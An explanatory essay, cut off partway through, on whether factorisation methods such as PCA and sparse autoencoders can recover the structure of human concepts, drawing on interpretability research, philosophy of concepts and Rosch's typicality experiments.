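# Whether learned factorisation methods can recover the structure of human concepts

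## Concepts, factorisation and what recovery would mean

Factorisation methods are statistical procedures that describe each item in a collection as a combination of learned components, or factors. The oldest in common use, principal component analysis, goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901. Psychologists apply these methods to people's judgements about words and objects, and AI researchers apply a recent relative, the sparse autoencoder, to the internal activity of language models. Both groups are drawn to the methods partly because they hope the factors will be the concepts people think with, or something close to them. In psychology, a concept is what a person uses to sort things, draw inferences and compose thoughts about a kind or a property. Concept names appear in capitals, as in BIRD and YELLOW.

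Suppose a method receives data on a few hundred animals, and one of the factors it returns is large for robins and canaries, smaller for penguins and near zero for trout. We could label that factor BIRD, though it might match only part of how people use the concept. People count a penguin as a bird while finding it a poor example of one, expect an unfamiliar bird to lay eggs, understand "yellow bird" on first hearing, and may think that birds fly because they have wings. How much of this learned factors can recover depends heavily on what "factor" and "recover" mean.

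### Factorisation with four objects

Take a table X with one row for each item and one column for each property, a property being any attribute people ascribe to a thing (psychologists usually say "feature"). Factorisation approximates X as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ ZD

Each row of D is one factor, written as a profile over the properties. Each row of Z holds one item's loadings, the amount of each factor that the item has. An item's reconstruction is the sum of all the factor profiles, each multiplied by the item's loading on that factor.

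*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the idea with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a simple version of this example, all four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. With only two factors, the following two sets of loadings both give the smallest possible squared error.

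| Item | Set A: living | Set A: animal versus plant | Set B: animal | Set B: plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rose | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In set B, the "animal" profile has 1 for growing, 1 for moving, ½ for flying, ½ for swimming and 0 elsewhere. In set A, the canary's values are the same, but they are the sum of a profile of living things in general and a profile of what separates animals from plants. Both sets rebuild exactly the same table, in which the canary and the salmon share these values and so can't be distinguished. For any invertible matrix M, ZD equals (ZM)(M⁻¹D), so there are always infinitely many sets of factors that fit equally well, and choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit.

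That something is a constraint, and the methods differ mainly in which one they impose. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each column's average and then takes perpendicular directions, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. On the four items, it returns the animal-versus-plant contrast first. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in Z and D, so profiles can only be added together, and it returns set B. Independent component analysis looks for factors that are statistically independent, meaning that an item's loading on one gives no information about its loading on another. In its classical form, it allows no more factors than measured dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning allows more factors than dimensions but requires each item to use only a few of them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance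 Estimation* (2023) points out that even k-means clustering, which assigns each item to a single group, fits the formula.

None of these constraints obviously holds for human concepts. For example, being a bird and being able to fly are far from independent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, raises the same worry about networks, whose underlying factors probably correlate and overlap in ways that PCA's perpendicular directions cannot capture.

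Saxe and colleagues extracted further factors with singular value decomposition, which is close to PCA without the subtraction of averages. After the animal–plant contrast came a bird–fish contrast and a flower–tree contrast. They interpreted an item's loading as its typicality, meaning how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Typical birds lie far out at one end of the bird–fish axis, typical fish at the other, and a rose near the middle. The loading is a weighted sum of the item's properties. The statistics of the whole table determine the weights, which is an improvement on earlier theories of typicality that often relied on an experimenter's choice. Still, the axis makes being a bird the opposite of being a fish, which is not how people use the word "bird".

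### The sparse autoencoder

Language models provide a different kind of table. At a given layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). Stacking many activations as rows gives an X whose columns have no names. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that performs approximate sparse dictionary learning on these rows. Its factors are called latents.

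The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, works as follows. An encoder compares the activation x with a learned pattern eᵢ for every latent i, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A decoder then multiplies each latent's learned direction dᵢ by the value fᵢ(x) and sums, with a constant vector c added:

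x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise, on average over a large body of text, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, with weight λ, and drives most latents to exactly zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the loss without increasing sparsity, by shrinking all the values and lengthening all the directions to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

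In the notation of the four-object table, the latents' values are a row of Z and the decoder directions are the rows of D. The encoder is new. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem to find each item's loadings, while an SAE approximates the answer with a single hidden layer (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025), which makes the method fast enough for very large models.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 per cent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One latent responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. This looks a little like typicality,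 and the researchers suggest that central examples may produce the strongest activity. They also suggest more mundane explanations, such as interference between directions or an imperfect SAE.

### Directions and superposition

The case for factorising a language model's activations into directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that these activations are sums of directions, each standing for one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divide the hypothesis into two parts: activations decompose into units that can be understood independently, and each unit corresponds to a direction, with its strength given by how far the activation extends in that direction. Their best-known example is from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". One reason they give for expecting this structure is that networks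 compute mostly by linear steps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one such step.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that this is true of some concepts. Probes are simple classifiers trained with labels to read a given concept from activations, and their successes support the weak version. Documented cases of non-linear representation count against the strong version, and the survey concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. SAEs are built on the assumption that it holds. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), most mainstream designs assume a deterministic linear relation between concepts and activations.

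The second assumption is superposition, which means that a network stores more directions than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that compressed five variables into two numbers. When the variables were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When each variable was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

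A smaller case shows why sparsity matters. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on–off variables in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives f₁, and the positive part of −h gives f₂. This fails only when both are on, since h is then zero. If each is on independently with probability p, the share of variance recovered is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rarely the variables are on. Reading such a code takes a non-linear step, which an SAE's encoder has and PCA lacks.

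Researchers have not settled whether large language models work this way. They often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence, but Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perfectly separate directions by 45 degrees also produces such neurons, even though the directions still don't overlap. Dictionary learning can also find interpretable latents where there is no superposition, so finding them does not confirm the hypothesis.

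### Whose structure?

A factor could be part of the structure of a table of animals, a network trained on text, or a person's knowledge of animals.

The structure of data is the easiest to define. Saxe and colleagues hid three categories in a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, each category a block of items that tended to share a block of properties. They derived a threshold for recovery that depends on block size and the signal-to-noise ratio; at a ratio of 1, forty items sharing forty properties are enough. Recovering such a category does not show that anybody thinks with it. A factorisation of animal genomes could well put crocodiles nearer to birds than to lizards, which would reflect the animals' ancestry but not how most people sort them. Tables of properties that people have listed are a mixed case, because the column headings already contain some of those people's concepts.

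A model's activations contain information about the data, which is easy to mistake for what the model has learned. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on chess moves, where the true board position is known. Predicting the board from SAE latents scored 0.85 out of 1. SAEs trained on an untrained network of the same design scored 0.01, so the latents depend on what the chess model had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the latents also miss some of it. At the first layer, where probes find little board information, the latents still scored 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when it excluded them. Almost all of the score at that layer therefore came from the starting position, which is the same in every game.

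The structure of human thought is the hardest to recover because researchers have only behaviour as evidence, and the terminology adds confusion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "concepts" for the latent variables whose sparse combination produces the data. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not be one that people can describe. Both usages are reasonable for studying networks, but under them an SAE could recover many concepts that no person has. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for this. If a protein-folding model relies on a chemical structure unknown to science, they want to count it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of the opposite error, projecting human concepts onto alien structure. They also point out that the variation available in the data limits what any method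 can separate. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, no factor will isolate sentiment, even though readers can easily tell the two apart.

### Four grades of recovery

The least demanding grade of recovery is predicting behaviour. A formula uses the factors to predict what people will do, for instance which of three animals they will pick as the odd one out. This is useful, but successful prediction doesn't determine what the factors are. Sets A and B rebuild the same table, so any prediction computed from that table is the same for both, even though only set B has a factor for animals.

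A stricter test is whether the same factors reappear when a researcher reruns the method from a new random start, on a fresh sample or with a different algorithm. Factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from their order and scale, and there are proofs of this for some methods. A method can reconstruct the data well without recovering the factors that produced it. Shi and colleagues report a test in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A factor that reappears every time may still not be a concept. PCA always returns the animal-versus-plant contrast from the four-object table, because its constraint requires something of that sort.

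A factor matches a single human concept, such as bird, if it is large for the things people call birds, including penguins and ostriches, and small for other things, such as bats and trout. A factor for songbirds alone would be small for bats and trout, but it would also be small for penguins and ostriches. SAE latents are often too narrow in this way, or fail to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Joshi and colleagues observe that a verbal description may predict when a latent is active without showing that the latent is the concept described, and that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

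The most demanding grade of recovery requires preserving the relations between concepts. Four relations matter most: typicality (a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is), combination (YELLOW and BIRD make YELLOW BIRD), hierarchy (every bird is an animal) and explanation (birds fly because they have wings). Singular value decomposition gives a plausible account of typicality, and Saxe and colleagues show that on hierarchical data it recovers broad distinctions before fine ones. Explanation looks harder for any method of the form X ≈ ZD, because a profile in D can record that wings and flight go together, but not which one explains the other.

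Shi and colleagues grade claims about networks on a six-level scale, from the presence of information in an activation to an account that predicts the network's behaviour under conditions not used to fit the account. Their third level, recovery of the directions themselves, is close to finding the same factors again. The upper levels concern the network's computation, not people. They caution that a claim at one level need not imply the levels below it, and the same is true of the four grades here. For example, rotating a set of factors leaves every distance between items unchanged, so a method can preserve which animals are close together even if none of its factors matches any single concept.

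## Philosophical arguments about whether concepts have parts

Factorisation describes each item as a sum of parts, so whether it can recover a concept depends partly on whether the concept has parts. The concept BIRD can be a row in the data table, which the method breaks into factors such as "winged" and "lays eggs". BIRD can also be a factor that the method uses to describe robins and penguins. The main theories of concepts lead to different expectations about both cases.

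### Definitions, family resemblance and prototypes

On the classical view, a concept is a definition. Smith and Medin (1981) begin their account of this view with the assumption that a concept is a summary, so BIRD contains one description of the whole class and no separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary. Every member of the class has all the properties in the description, and nothing else does. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor built a theory of word meaning along these lines in 1963. They broke each sense of a word into semantic markers that recur across the vocabulary, such as Human, Male and Young, and a remainder specific to that sense. "Bachelor" can mean an unmarried man or a young fur seal without a mate, and both senses include the marker Male.

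If Katz and Fodor were right, a factorisation of word meanings should find a modest number of factors that many words share, with loadings of 0 or 1. Every word for a kind of bird would have all the factors of "animal" plus some more, so the hierarchy of kinds would need no separate explanation. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a fairly similar structure. But good definitions are scarce. Grindrod (2026) recounts in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that Fodor later turned against the theory, complaining among other things that the project had few successes beyond "bachelor" and "vixen".

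Ludwig Wittgenstein had already suggested why definitions might be hard to find. Some games involve competition, some luck and some only amusement, and no property seems to be common to them all. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. A factor that sums several properties can still distinguish such a category. Suppose three games have the pairs of properties AB, BC and AC, and everything else has at most one of A, B and C. The three games share no single property, but the sum A + B + C is 2 for each game and at most 1 for anything else.

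Prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch and others developed in the 1970s, treats concepts as weighted sums of this kind. BIRD consists of properties that matter to different degrees. An item with enough of them is a bird, and an item with most of them is a typical one. The properties go beyond appearance. Hampton (1998) asked people to group the attributes that others had listed for categories, and reports that the groups included function, location and behaviour. If a concept is a prototype, a single factor could be the whole concept, with the property weights as its profile and an item's typicality as that item's loading. Prototype theory suits factorisation better than any other position does, so the main objection to prototypes matters here.

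### The argument from PET FISH

Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), call it the Standard Objection. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Thought is productive: people can think indefinitely many thoughts that they have never had before.
2. To explain this, concepts must be compositional, meaning that the contents of the parts and the way they combine determine the content of the whole.
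3. Prototypes are not compositional.
4. Therefore concepts are not prototypes.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe systematicity, a companion to productivity. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Compositionality is the classic explanation of both systematicity and productivity.

PET FISH is the standard example for step 3. A typical pet is furry and affectionate, and a typical fish is grey and lives in the sea, but a typical pet fish is small and orange and lives in a bowl. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, uses the examples of the goldfish and the guppy, which match the pet fish prototype well even though that prototype is not simply PET joined to FISH. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith described the difficulty in 1981 using fuzzy set theory, in which an item belongs to a category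 to a degree between 0 and 1, and its score for a conjunction is the lower of its two separate scores. If a guppy scores 0.6 as a pet and 0.7 as a fish, it should score 0.6 as a pet fish. Intuitively, a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish, so its score should be above 0.7. Multiplying the scores gives 0.42 and averaging them gives 0.65, which are also too low.

The example is just as much a problem for a linear factorisation. If the loadings for "pet fish" are the sum of the loadings for "pet" and "fish", the reconstruction is the sum of the two words' profiles, and bowls cannot become important in it unless they were already important in one of those profiles. The method could learn an extra factor for PET FISH, but that factor would store the phrase as a whole instead of composing it from its parts, and every new phrase would need another factor.

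One reply gives prototypes more internal structure. In *Combining Prototypes* (1988), Smith, Osherson and two colleagues propose a model for combining an adjective with a noun. The noun's prototype has dimensions, such as colour and shape, each with its usual values and a weight. The adjective replaces the value on one dimension and raises that dimension's weight. Jönsson and Hampton illustrate this with BLUE APPLE, which keeps the roundness, peel, seeds and taste of an apple but swaps its usual colours for blue. This differs from adding factors, since adding BLUE to an apple would leave the red in place.

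The model's prediction that the other properties carry over applies only when the phrase is new and the adjective is compatible with the noun, and PET changes much more about a fish than one dimension. Even in simple cases the inheritance is imperfect. In a 2007 study by Connolly, Fodor and colleagues, people were less confident that baby ducks have webbed feet than that ducks do. *Combining Prototypes* also allows that a prototype does not exhaust a concept, and it sets aside combinations that have no prototype. Few people, for example, have a prototype of a chair bought on a Wednesday. If a concept has a prototype for sorting things and something else for composing thoughts, the Standard Objection loses its force, but proponents of this view then have to say what the something else is, and the obvious candidate is a definition.

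### How people combine categories

Formal rules for combining concepts rely on people at least respecting the logic of sets, so that anything in PETS AND FISH is in both PETS and FISH. The psychologist James Hampton found that people often don't. In his experiments on conjunctions in the 1980s, people tended to deny that chess is a sport but accept that it is a sport which is a game. He calls this overextension. In two further experiments, people rated items for membership and typicality in categories such as FRUITS and VEGETABLES, and then in FRUITS OR VEGETABLES. Some items were again overextended. Others were underextended, meaning that people accepted them in one of the two categories but rejected them from the combination, which ought to be the larger class.

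Noisy ratings near the edge of a category could produce some violations by chance. But overextension also occurred with ambiguous coloured letters and cartoon faces, where a strong match to one category could make up for a borderline match to the other. A sum with a threshold allows this kind of compensation, unlike the intersection of two sets.

Hampton's disjunctions did not follow the rules of logic, but he could predict an item's typicality in the combination from its typicality in the two parts, using a regression with a negative interaction term. The formula adds the two scores and subtracts an amount proportional to their product, so an item typical of both parts gets less than the sum of its scores. Such a combination is predictable from its parts but not linear. A factorisation could supply the two scores, but the rule for combining them would have to come from elsewhere.

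Prototype theorists have also questioned how much composition thought requires. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, concede that prototypes fail the strict principle of compositionality and propose a weaker one, in which the parts and how they are combined determine the content of the whole "together with general knowledge". For example, people know that pet fish live in bowls because they have seen them there. Hampton and Jönsson argue that the weaker principle is enough to explain what philosophers wanted compositionality to explain. But somebody who has never seen or heard of a pet fish still understands the phrase, so general knowledge may explain why a goldfish comes to mind without explaining what makes the phrase intelligible.

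The PET FISH example is therefore good evidence that a concept is more than its prototype. It gives no reason to think that people lack prototypes, or that learned factors cannot recover them. A factor could match typicality for BIRD very closely without helping to predict typicality for YELLOW BIRD.

### Concepts without parts

Fodor rejected both definitions and prototypes, and concluded that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, a position called atomism. Stainton and Viger explain in their review that his book *Concepts* (1998) starts from a representational theory of mind, in which thinking is the processing of mental symbols. On his account, DOG is about dogs because of a reliable causal connection with dogs. Thinking of dogs also leads people to think of pets and chasers of cats, examples given in another review, *The Concept Concept* (Keil, 2000). For Fodor, these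 are things people believe about dogs, and somebody could lack any of these beliefs and still have the concept. *Lexical Atomism* also concludes that atomism is the best theory available, and gives examples of how unreliably the visible parts of words combine. For instance, "music" gives "musical", but "art" does not give "artal".

Atomism does not make a clear prediction about factorisation. It is compatible with a dictionary in which BIRD is one factor and FISH another, which is what many researchers hope to get from an SAE. But atomists deny that BIRD itself breaks down into WINGED, FEATHERED and EGG-LAYING. A factorisation of words that represents "bird" as a sum of such factors would seem to refute atomism, but an atomist can answer that the factors represent what people know about birds, not what the concept consists of. The equation X ≈ ZD does not distinguish between these two interpretations.

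An atomist could fully accept a factorisation that gives every item its own factor, so that Z has 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and D is the original table. This factorisation fits the data perfectly, but the method has learned nothing. A method learns something only when several items have to share factors, and Fodor excluded shared factors from the concept. Finding one factor per concept is therefore weak evidence for atomism if the method had enough factors to give each concept its own.

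Atomism also needs a way to put atoms together. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same three concepts, so adding them up gives the same result for both. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed by implementing an ordinary symbolic system. Millière and Buckner describe more recent work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models add a kind of shared tag to the vectors for an entity and its attribute. This partly answers the problem, because a sum can record who did what if some of its terms mark roles. On artificial tests, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures and very poor at building structures deeper than those in training, though some of these failures seem to come from quirks in how the tests encode meaning.

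### Webs, theories and regions

Holists reject atomism because they think a concept gets its content from its inferential links to other concepts. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, DOG would be a different concept without its links to ANIMAL and BARK. Piantadosi and Hill have used this idea to argue that language models can learn meanings from text alone. The standing objection is that changing any link might change every concept, in which case no two people share any concepts. If holism is right, no single factor could be a concept. Factorisation could still recover the pattern of relations, because rotating the factors changes each of them but preserves the distances between items.

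The theory view, which Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin set out in 1985, treats explanation as central to concepts. Their best-known example is a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. People conclude that he is drunk because that explains what he did, although no one would list jumping into pools as a property of drunk people. Factorising listed properties would show that slurred speech and unsteadiness go together, but it would provide no way to infer that the guest is drunk.

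Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric theory of concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). In this theory, experience has dimensions, such as hue, saturation and brightness, which group into domains, such as colour. A natural property is a convex region of a domain, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is also red. These regions are convex if people assign each thing to the nearest prototype by straight-line distance, because the boundaries between prototypes are then flat. An ordinary concept such as APPLE combines regions from several domains.

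On this theory, factors would be the dimensions and concepts would be regions, which does not fit SAEs neatly. A latent is active wherever eᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. That set is convex but extends without limit away from the boundary. RED borders orange on one side and purple on the other, so picking it out along a line takes at least two latents. The best example of red is also in the middle of its region, whereas a latent's value keeps rising with distance from the boundary. The mismatch largely disappears if all activations have the same length, because they then lie on a sphere and the boundary cuts off a rounded cap, with the highest value at its centre.

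The space alone also doesn't determine how many regions there should be. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on how languages divide up a standard colour chart. The divisions closely match those that a mathematical trade-off between accuracy and economy would produce, and languages differ mainly in how they balance the two. A language with more colour words divides the chart more finely. If concepts in general work like this, there is no single correct number of factors to look for.

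In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Edouard Machery questions the search for one structure. He argues that "concept" covers prototypes, memories of particular examples and small theories, and that a person may have all three for dogs. In his view, the three have too little in common for a single science of concepts. If he is right, a method that recovers the structure behind similarity ratings might recover only prototypes. This warning seems sensible even for those who want to keep using the word "concept".

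### Latents as parts of meaning

SAEs revived interest in the decompositional theory. A model's vector for "king" might be a sum of latents for masculine, royal and leader, much as Katz and Fodor would have proposed. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and asks whether it holds for language models, without assuming that people must work the same way. The view would offer a simple explanation of how context changes a word's meaning. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model could remove ferocious and large from "lion" and add cuddly and soft.

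An SAE can rebuild activations by adding latents, but this shows only that the vectors have reusable parts, not that meanings do. Grindrod illustrates the difference with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and a stock of them could rebuild many words, but no strip would be part of any word's meaning. The fact that people can interpret many latents is better evidence that meanings have parts, though still not conclusive.

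Grindrod then takes Fodor's objections to decomposition and considers how SAEs might help:

| Objection to decomposition | Possible answer from SAEs |
|---|---|
| W. V. Quine argued that nobody can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact without circularity, so nobody can say what belongs in a definition | The distinction may be an empirical matter, and the discovery of latents may provide a basis for it |
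| Attempts at definition have nearly all failed | Earlier theories allowed a part only to be present or absent, while latents contribute by degrees |
| Studies of children and of language processing give little sign that people build word meanings from simpler ones | Latents found in large amounts of real language use are evidence of another kind |
| Take COLOUR out of RED and what remains does not seem to be a possible meaning | None that Grindrod endorses; degrees make it worse, since it is unclear what "king" would mean with half the royalty |

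The reply about children is the weakest for a question about human concepts. A decomposition that works for text could be completely unlike the concepts of the people who wrote the text, and finding more latents will not change that. The appeal to degrees is more promising because it removes a restriction in the old theory and agrees with what psychologists found about typicality.

Grindrod argues against the view by looking at the latents themselves. One example is the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, chosen because unusually few latents are active there. A latent for "grow" and its inflections is active at 45 per cent of its maximum. Three weaker ones respond to words ending in "-ing", to first-person words and the passage of time, and to verbs involving the body. These latents describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but one latent carries almost all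 of the meaning of "grow". A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, included latents for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, the "namespace" keyword in computer code and aviation regulations. It is hard to see how other meanings could be built from these.

Sparsity may be part of the reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to find basic parts. A small SAE might learn one latent each for circle, square, red, blue and green, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by learning a latent for each of the six combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active, but these latents are no longer basic parts.

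Grindrod concludes that the feature composition view is not currently plausible, but that a form of holism is still tenable. On this view, latents are units of meaning at the same level as words, and both get their meaning from their neighbours. Two models give a word the same meaning to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both, even if the spaces have different dimensions. This account requires the units to be countable. Directions form a continuum, but Grindrod sees a reason to think that meanings are discrete, or mostly so, because we don't expect to find one exactly halfway between salt and air conditioning.

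One hand-picked word and dozens of machine-written labels are weak evidence about dictionaries with millions of entries, and Grindrod notes that one of the labels for "growing" looks inaccurate. The two pictures also differ less than the argument requires. If factor profiles are perpendicular and of length 1, the dot product of two items' rows is the sum, over all factors, of the products of their loadings, so items are close because they share factors. A map of neighbours and a list of components can then describe the same table, and neither is enough to establish which of them explains the meaning.

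### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher whose work Grindrod cites, has argued against a more ambitious claim about models, the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a large enough catalogue of latents would completely describe what a network computes. Smith accepts that many directions stand for recognisable things but rejects the inference that all of them do.

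Part of his case is that it is unclear which concepts are simple. GREYHOUND, for example, could be a separate simple concept or a variety of DOG, and he doubts that the world is already divided into the units a catalogue would need. A larger dictionary will not settle the question, since in the limit an SAE could give every data point its own latent, which is again the trivial factorisation that fits perfectly and gives no insight. He also points out that a network may need internal bookkeeping, like a loop counter in a computer program, that matches nothing in the text and makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure.

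His deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board, but must then still choose a move on the imagined board. At some point the player must be disposed to move knights correctly without consulting a further representation of the rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations, and no single part of it has to contain the reason. If some of a network's knowledge is tacit, no list of latents will include it. The same could be true of people. Many fine musicians cannot read music, and they may have nothing in their heads that corresponds to the terms of music theory.

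One reply to Smith is that no current experiment can show whether the strong hypothesis is false or whether it is true and humans cannot understand some of the directions. Smith proposes looking for structures that have a clear function in a network but do not fit the one-direction pattern, and researchers have reported some. Another reply is that we should expect directions when a network has to combine several things and also make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, because a flat decision boundary has exactly one direction perpendicular to it. This is a decent argument for those cases, but it does not show how common they are. Smith has since said that he should have been more confident, because the hypothesis leads to a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a latent, what understands the latent? This objection seems too quick, because the regress is a problem only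 for those who think that activation is the whole of understanding. The usual answer is that the latent matters because of what the rest of the network does with it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt on other grounds that a network has one true decomposition. They note that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and they recommend the same tolerance for networks, where a decomposition is good if it helps to explain, predict or control. This advice is reasonable for networks but transfers less well to human concepts, because a decomposition might be very useful without showing whether people think with BIRD.

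### Correlating with a thing and being about it

The fact that a latent responds to bridges is weak evidence that it represents them, because any system that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever shaped the text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to identify three further criteria. The latent should respond to the bridge under many descriptions, and it does so in several languages and for images. It should reach its highest values only for that bridge. It should also affect what the model does, as it did when Anthropic's researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and the model claimed to be the bridge. Grindrod cautions that such interventions often use values that never occur naturally and frequently make a model produce nonsense.

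The hardest requirement is that the latent can be wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by appealing to function. On this view, the state is about flies because evolution selected it for catching flies, so it is mistaken when a bee triggers it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that training is also a kind of selection and can give latents functions. Millière and Buckner are more cautious, because training to predict the next word clearly selects for tracking grammar, but less clearly for tracking bridges themselves, as opposed to talk of bridges.

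Millière and Buckner set out a test using grammatical number. A probe must be able to read singular or plural from the model's activations on new sentences, and removing that information must make the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. If the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, the probe reads "plural" from the activation, and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is fair evidence that the model misrepresented the subject as plural. The standard of correctness has to come from a theory of what the state is for, since the probe and the interventions do not supply it by themselves.

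Even a latent that passes may not represent the concept it is labelled with. Räz describes an image classifier with a unit that responds to aeroplanes, and notes that the network might be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. A set of examples settles what a concept covers only for those examples, and two concepts that cover the same things can still support different inferences. A latent's value is also easy to misread. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a higher value may mean more red in a latent for redness, but in a latent for a particular bridge, it more plausibly means that the text gives stronger evidence of the bridge or makes it more prominent. A latent for birds that is high for robins and low for penguins could therefore be tracking typicality, or how clearly the passage is about birds.

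The same problem is harder to solve for factors drawn from people's judgements. A factor that is large for everything people call a bird correlates with BIRD, but researchers cannot directly increase it in a person's mind to test whether the person uses it. They have to infer this from how people sort things, how quickly they do it and which mistakes they make.

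## Experiments on how people categorise and judge similarity

### Typicality and shared properties

In the early 1970s, Rosch found that people can readily rate how typical an item is of its category. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for what determines these ratings. They chose 20 members from each of six categories. The furniture items, for example, ranged from a chair to a telephone. Four hundred students listed properties of the items, with 90 seconds for each item and 20 students per item. Each property scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its properties' scores. Rankings by this score and by typicality were strongly correlated, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

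Hardly any property belonged to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles had 36 properties in common, but the five least typical had only two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has defining properties because they think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common.

We can express this result almost exactly as a factor model. If x is an item's row of 0s and 1s, and n lists how many members have each property, the item's score is x · n, its loading on a factor with profile n. Repeatedly recomputing the property weights from the scores and the scores from the new weights, with rescaling, leads to the first factor of a singular value decomposition, so the 1975 measure is the first step of a factorisation.

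Typical items also lay near the centre of a map the researchers built from similarity ratings within each category. This is compatible with typical items having high loadings, even though a high loading seems to put an item at one end of an axis. The squared distance from x to the category average m is ‖x‖² − 2x · m + ‖m‖². Rosch and Mervis found that items had roughly equal numbers of properties, so ‖x‖² is nearly constant, and the items with the highest loadings are closest to the average.

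Rosch and Mervis also made artificial categories out of letter strings, because correlations in natural categories cannot show that shared properties cause typicality. Strings that shared more letters with others in their category were easier to learn, and people identified them faster and rated them as more typical.

### The basic level

People can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list properties for 90 names at three such levels of generality. They kept a property if at least six of the 20 students given a name listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the number of properties per name, averaged over several names at the two lower levels.

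| Top category | Top level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 (such as chair) | 7.8 (such as kitchen chair) |
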